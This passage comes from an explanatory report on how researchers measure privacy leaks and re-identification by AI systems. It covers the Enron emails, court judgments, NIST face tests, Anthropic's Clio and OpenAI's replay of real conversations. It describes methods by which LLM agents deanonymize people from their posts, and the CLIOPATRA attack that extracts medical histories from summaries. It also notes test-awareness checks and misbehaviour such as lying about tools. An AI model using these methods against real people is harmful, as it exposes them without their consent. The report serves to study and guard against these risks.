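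AI agents have since re-identified some of the participants. Lermen and colleagues, whose results on 33 of the scientists appeared earlier, estimate that their agents correctly identified at least nine of the 125 scientists in the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) had already linked six of the scientists' interviews to specific published work, in some cases uniquely identifying the interviewee. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checks.

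All these figures are uncertain because there is no answer key to check them against. They may include some wrong names and leave out participants whom a better system would find. The rate for scientists doesn't apply to everyone, since a scientist's work usually leaves more public records than an office assistant's.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the dataset, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

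However, the interviewing AI had also told people in the general workforce group that anything they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could reasonably have taken this as a promise of anonymity. Agreeing to publication is different from agreeing to be identified, and someone who answers questions about their work may not realise which details could identify them.

According to Li, some participants criticised colleagues or collaborators, and others described uses of AI that might break their employer's or a journal's rules. Naming a participant could also harm people who were never interviewed, by revealing whom the participant criticised.

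The risk can grow after volunteers sign the consent form. An interview about an unfinished project may become identifiable once the results are published, and later AI systems may find connections that today's miss. For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses and share participants' data with outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices people make during the session. Participants can use those choices to limit what the company releases, but not to withdraw transcripts that other people have already downloaded.

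## Real records tested under restrictions

People with the most to lose from a leak seldom volunteer for tests, so researchers also use people's records without asking them. They try to limit the harm in several ways. Some reuse records that are already public. Others take a link that someone published, hide it, and check whether a system can recover it. A US government agency keeps its photographs private and tests software that developers send in. AI companies analyse their own users' conversations and publish only totals.

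### Old emails and court judgments

Researchers keep using the Enron emails, which a US regulator made public, because they can check a model's answers against them. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used more than 600,000 emails by 158 employees to compile 3,294 pairs of names and email addresses and 3,113 pairs of names and phone numbers.

Testers also know that some models were trained on the emails, because The Pile, a public collection of training text, includes them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts an address or phone number as leaked only if it appears in both the original emails and The Pile, which leaves 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. This rule excludes made-up addresses that a model generates in a valid format.

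Testing with real records does not rule out lucky guesses. Enron's own addresses follow the pattern firstname.surname, which a model could guess, so *DecodingTrust* (2023) excludes them and tests only about 3,300 others. Scoring can also reward guessing. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) averages the success rates for the whole address, the part before the @ sign and the domain. A model that got every domain right and nothing else would have a "leakage rate" of 33% without revealing a complete address.

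The employees wrote these emails to colleagues, friends and family, and neither they nor the recipients chose to publish them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) appeals to "accepted norms" for using old datasets and points out that it discloses nothing new. Disclosing nothing new limits the extra harm but doesn't amount to consent. Preparing a test can expose the data further. To match phone numbers with their owners, the 2023 study ran the emails through ChatGPT, and so sent them to another company.

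The emails are more than 20 years old and come from the staff of one American energy company, though *Decomposed Trust* calls them a realistic proxy for privacy risks in real deployments. An office phone number in an email signature may recur hundreds of times, which gives a model far more chances to memorise it than a number someone mentions once. The emails' presence in The Pile helps testers check what a finished model remembers. However, it makes it harder to tell what a model newly memorises when fine-tuned on the emails, and it may have affected Google's comparison of real emails with canaries.

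The European Court of Human Rights is the other common source. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) uses the Court's documents because anyone can redistribute them and nobody had already anonymised them. The Court tells applicants that its documents are public by default, a warning Enron's employees never had. But people who turn to an international court may feel they have little choice, and the relatives and witnesses named in a judgment did not apply to the Court.

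Annotators marked direct identifiers, such as names, and details that could identify someone when combined. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) used 127 of the cases to test whether a system could restore the hidden details. The system could consult summaries, legal reports and articles that a language model had written about the cases in one version of the test, and the original judgments in the other.

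The second version is a deliberate worst case because the library contains the answers. Few patients have an uncensored copy of their hospital letters online, so success on court cases is weak evidence of the risk to patients. Even without the library, a model may recall a name from judgments in its training data instead of working it out. One of the study's two scores can also overstate accuracy, because it measures the share of words in the guess that appear in the original. For example, "Warsaw" would get full marks for "Warsaw District Court".

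*Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) tests GPT-Neo, an open model, on both sources. GPT-Neo had already trained on the Enron emails, so the paper tests it on them without further training, but it fine-tunes the model on the court cases before testing. The court cases in effect serve as canaries that contain real people's data.

Public records also cover only some kinds of personal detail. *RAT-Bench* (2026) notes that privacy limits what test makers can release and that extending hand-labelled real text to new subjects or languages is extremely expensive.

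### Links that people published themselves

Lermen and colleagues ran their Hacker News test on 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, to avoid identifying anyone who was trying to stay anonymous. A language model removed the user's name, personal websites, social media handles and code repositories from a description of each user, but left in employers, interests and the names of people they knew. The system reached the 67% recall and 90% precision reported earlier using what remained.

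A second design needs no real names. Lermen and colleagues split one Reddit user's history into two parts, treated them as separate accounts, and asked the system to match them. They know the answer for certain because they made the split. They did this in two ways:

- By community: one part held a user's posts in the main film forum and the other held their posts in five smaller ones. The system matched 8.5% of 9,781 users at 90% precision. Among users who had mentioned only one film in both parts, it matched 3.1%, and among those who had mentioned ten or more, 48.1%.
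- By time: the parts came from before and after a one-year gap, so that both would not discuss the same news. The system matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

The researchers expect both designs to overstate recall. People who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than those who don't. Two halves of one account are also naturally alike, whereas someone who opens a second account to discuss a divorce may avoid their usual subjects. The filters also raise recall, since the film test left out anyone who hadn't mentioned a shared title and the other test required fairly active users.

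Memorization could also inflate the results. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so a model might have memorized the link the researchers removed. They point out that the system did better when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that memorization alone doesn't explain its success.

### Whether wrong guesses carry over

Lermen and colleagues expect the false positive rate to stay the same for ordinary accounts, so they conclude that when the system identifies someone, the identification will probably be correct in any setting.

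That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the false positive rate stays exactly the same. In the Hacker News test, the system gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%. If it identifies fewer people correctly and still names 7.4% wrongly, a larger share of its answers will be wrong. In a stricter test on 987 LinkedIn profiles, a different version of the system had 45.1% recall at 99% precision, which implies wrong matches for about 0.46% of people. The table shows what would happen to precision at lower recall:

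| Recall on harder targets | Precision with 7.4% wrong names | Precision with 0.46% wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 86% | 99% |
| 20% | 73% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 12% | 69% |

The argument therefore works much better for the stricter setting, which is the kind the researchers recommend. But 0.46% of 987 people is only four or five wrong matches, so the rate is uncertain. The table also assumes that every target has a match, and targets without one can add wrong matches but no correct ones.

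The false positive rate may also be higher for people who hide their identity better, for example by giving a false home town and job. The only test on people who really were anonymous, the 33 scientists interviewed by Anthropic's AI, produced two apparent errors. That is 6%, close to the Hacker News rate, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%.

The split histories could provide a better check. Researchers could apply one confidence threshold to everyone and compare how often the system wrongly matches users who share one film title and users who share ten. If it makes more wrong matches when users share fewer titles, the argument fails.

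An ethics board at ETH Zurich approved the study. The people in it had agreed to be findable but had not agreed to take part in this test. Models from several companies processed their profiles. Splitting one person's history and testing whether a model can match the parts is safer, because a correct match doesn't reveal the person's name.

### Photographs that developers never see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the test data and asks developers for their software. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports a test of 203 face search algorithms, mainly on 26.6 million police photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST calls such data "sequestered", meaning developers can't use them for training or for their own tests.

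NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) sets out the procedure for a test on video. A developer signs an agreement, adapts the software to NIST's published interface, and uses a validation package to check that it runs correctly. The developer then encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link.

NIST has rules to stop the photographs from leaking to developers. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), Grother and colleagues say the software may not contact any server or adapt to the photographs it processes. A developer can usually submit only once every four months, partly because frequent results would let it tune its software to the hidden data. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025) keeps the four-month limit for most of its tests.

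NIST's collections are large enough to measure very rare errors. The generated-face comparison described earlier used 3,000 different-person pairs per dataset, too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports one company's result at that false match rate in NIST's current verification test, which has more than 350 algorithms. The company's algorithm missed 1.08% of genuine matches between border photographs.

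Real photographs also contain problems that few people would think to invent. In 2019, the lowest error rate was 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Among the remaining misses, the NIST team found people who had aged or had bruises and bandages, a second face printed on a T-shirt, and pictures with no face in them. Some photographs were also filed under the wrong identity, so the official answer key itself contained mistakes.

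Outsiders and developers can read the rules and compare the scores, but they can't inspect the images to see why a system failed. ROC (2024), a face recognition company, said it was unclear which errors remained in tests where most systems now score very highly, and suggested that NIST publish an analysis of those errors.

The photographs don't represent every use. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects that NIST doesn't regularly test on the blurred, badly lit or partly hidden faces that police often take from surveillance cameras. The 2024 video test partly addresses this objection by including footage from more than 300 metres away and from cameras pointing steeply down.

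Withholding pictures prevents new exposure, but the people in them still haven't consented to their use. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* covers a 2019 investigation by Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and OS Keyes. They found that the programme used pictures of visa applicants, people under arrest, dead people and exploited children. NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own work, that its use had gone through human-subject review, and that the child exploitation images had never left the Department of Homeland Security. NIST does let developers download a sample of police photographs, some of which, according to the three researchers, show people before trial.

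NIST's tests measure whether software can match faces, not whether a chatbot will name a stranger. The same arrangement would work for chatbots only if the company let testers run its model on their own computers, because otherwise every test question would send the company another photograph.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study how people use the chatbot Claude. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. The software groups similar answers, drops groups with too few conversations or users, and has Claude describe the remaining groups.

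According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), everyone who uses the tool for research, including the company's own staff, sees group names, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. The document's privacy analysis doesn't cover how Anthropic handles user data in general.

In a pilot this year, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's staff checked every group description first, and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Anthropic has published what the teams received, so outsiders can check whether the teams' conclusions follow from the descriptions, but not whether the descriptions match the conversations.

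*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch because no one can read the originals. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there did not work properly on Claude users' conversations.

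Anthropic warns that Claude, if asked to name a problem in every conversation, will find one even when nothing is wrong. This would be a serious problem for measuring leaks. A better question could be whether the assistant gave out someone's home address, with "no" allowed as an answer. But Claude still wouldn't know whether the address was correct, so the result would be a count of apparent leaks.

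The summaries can also leak identifying details. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that these details could survive several layers of protection if all the layers fail on the same cases. Unusual names that language models overlook are an obvious example. To test the published descriptions, Anthropic gave them to a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The team identified no users, though it linked one group to a popular open-source program.

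In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patients' chats they targeted. They assume the attacker can add conversations to the sample. Anthropic considers this possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues answer that opening the system to outside researchers makes such an attack easier and more tempting.

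The two results are compatible. The Imperial team examined real output that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with, but the team had no list of true facts to look for in it. Annamalai and colleagues had such a list because they invented the patients. Neither test shows how often a normal summary reveals something about a real user.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. A third model checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing hateful content.

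The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Software removed account details and identifying information beforehand, and the paper reports only totals. In separate work, OpenAI uses AI judges to review millions of conversations and quote evidence of what went wrong, so anyone who reads those findings may see parts of users' messages.

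Tests that replay real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests than artificial ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a typical error of 1.5 times the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the method was no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model, though it did better where rates changed substantially.

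None of the 20 categories covers leaks of personal data, and the method would need changes to measure them. An assistant can't repeat a phone number that the software has already removed from the conversation. Replacing the removed numbers with made-up ones would solve this, but it would have the drawbacks of surrogate identifiers. The method would also miss rare leaks. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a leak that happened once in 400,000 messages would occur 2,500 times a day.

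Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to compare five OpenAI models and predict how often they misbehave in actual use. Within each category of misbehaviour, the models' ranking on WildChat had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in actual use. Of the predicted rates, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate.

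Estimates from WildChat agree moderately with the true rates on which kinds of misbehaviour are more common, but only weakly on how common each kind is. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly short, and errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. Other researchers can repeat the WildChat half of this comparison, but they have to rely on OpenAI's figures for the true rates.

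### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Realism | Known answers | What outsiders can check | Remaining risk to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails and court cases | Real but old or specialised | Yes | Nearly everything | Repeated use of records they can't withdraw |
| Hidden links | Current, but from people who were open about their identity | Yes | Method and totals | Companies process their profiles; the attack could be misused |
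| Split histories | Current, but the halves are unusually alike | Yes | Method and totals | Lower, since no name is at stake |
| NIST's photographs | Real, mostly clear portraits | Yes, with some filing errors | Rules and scores | Large collections held without consent |
| Anthropic Insights | Current conversations | No | Published summaries | Details may survive in a summary |
| Replayed conversations | Current, without identifying details | Not for personal facts | The WildChat version | The company keeps and reuses private chats |

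The methods closest to current use have no list of correct personal facts to check answers against, and the records that anyone can check are the least like today's conversations. NIST's arrangement is the best of these for comparing face recognition systems because it combines known answers with an independent tester. A similar test for chatbots would need an outside body to hold real people's facts and run the model on its own computers, so AI companies would have to trust that body with their models.
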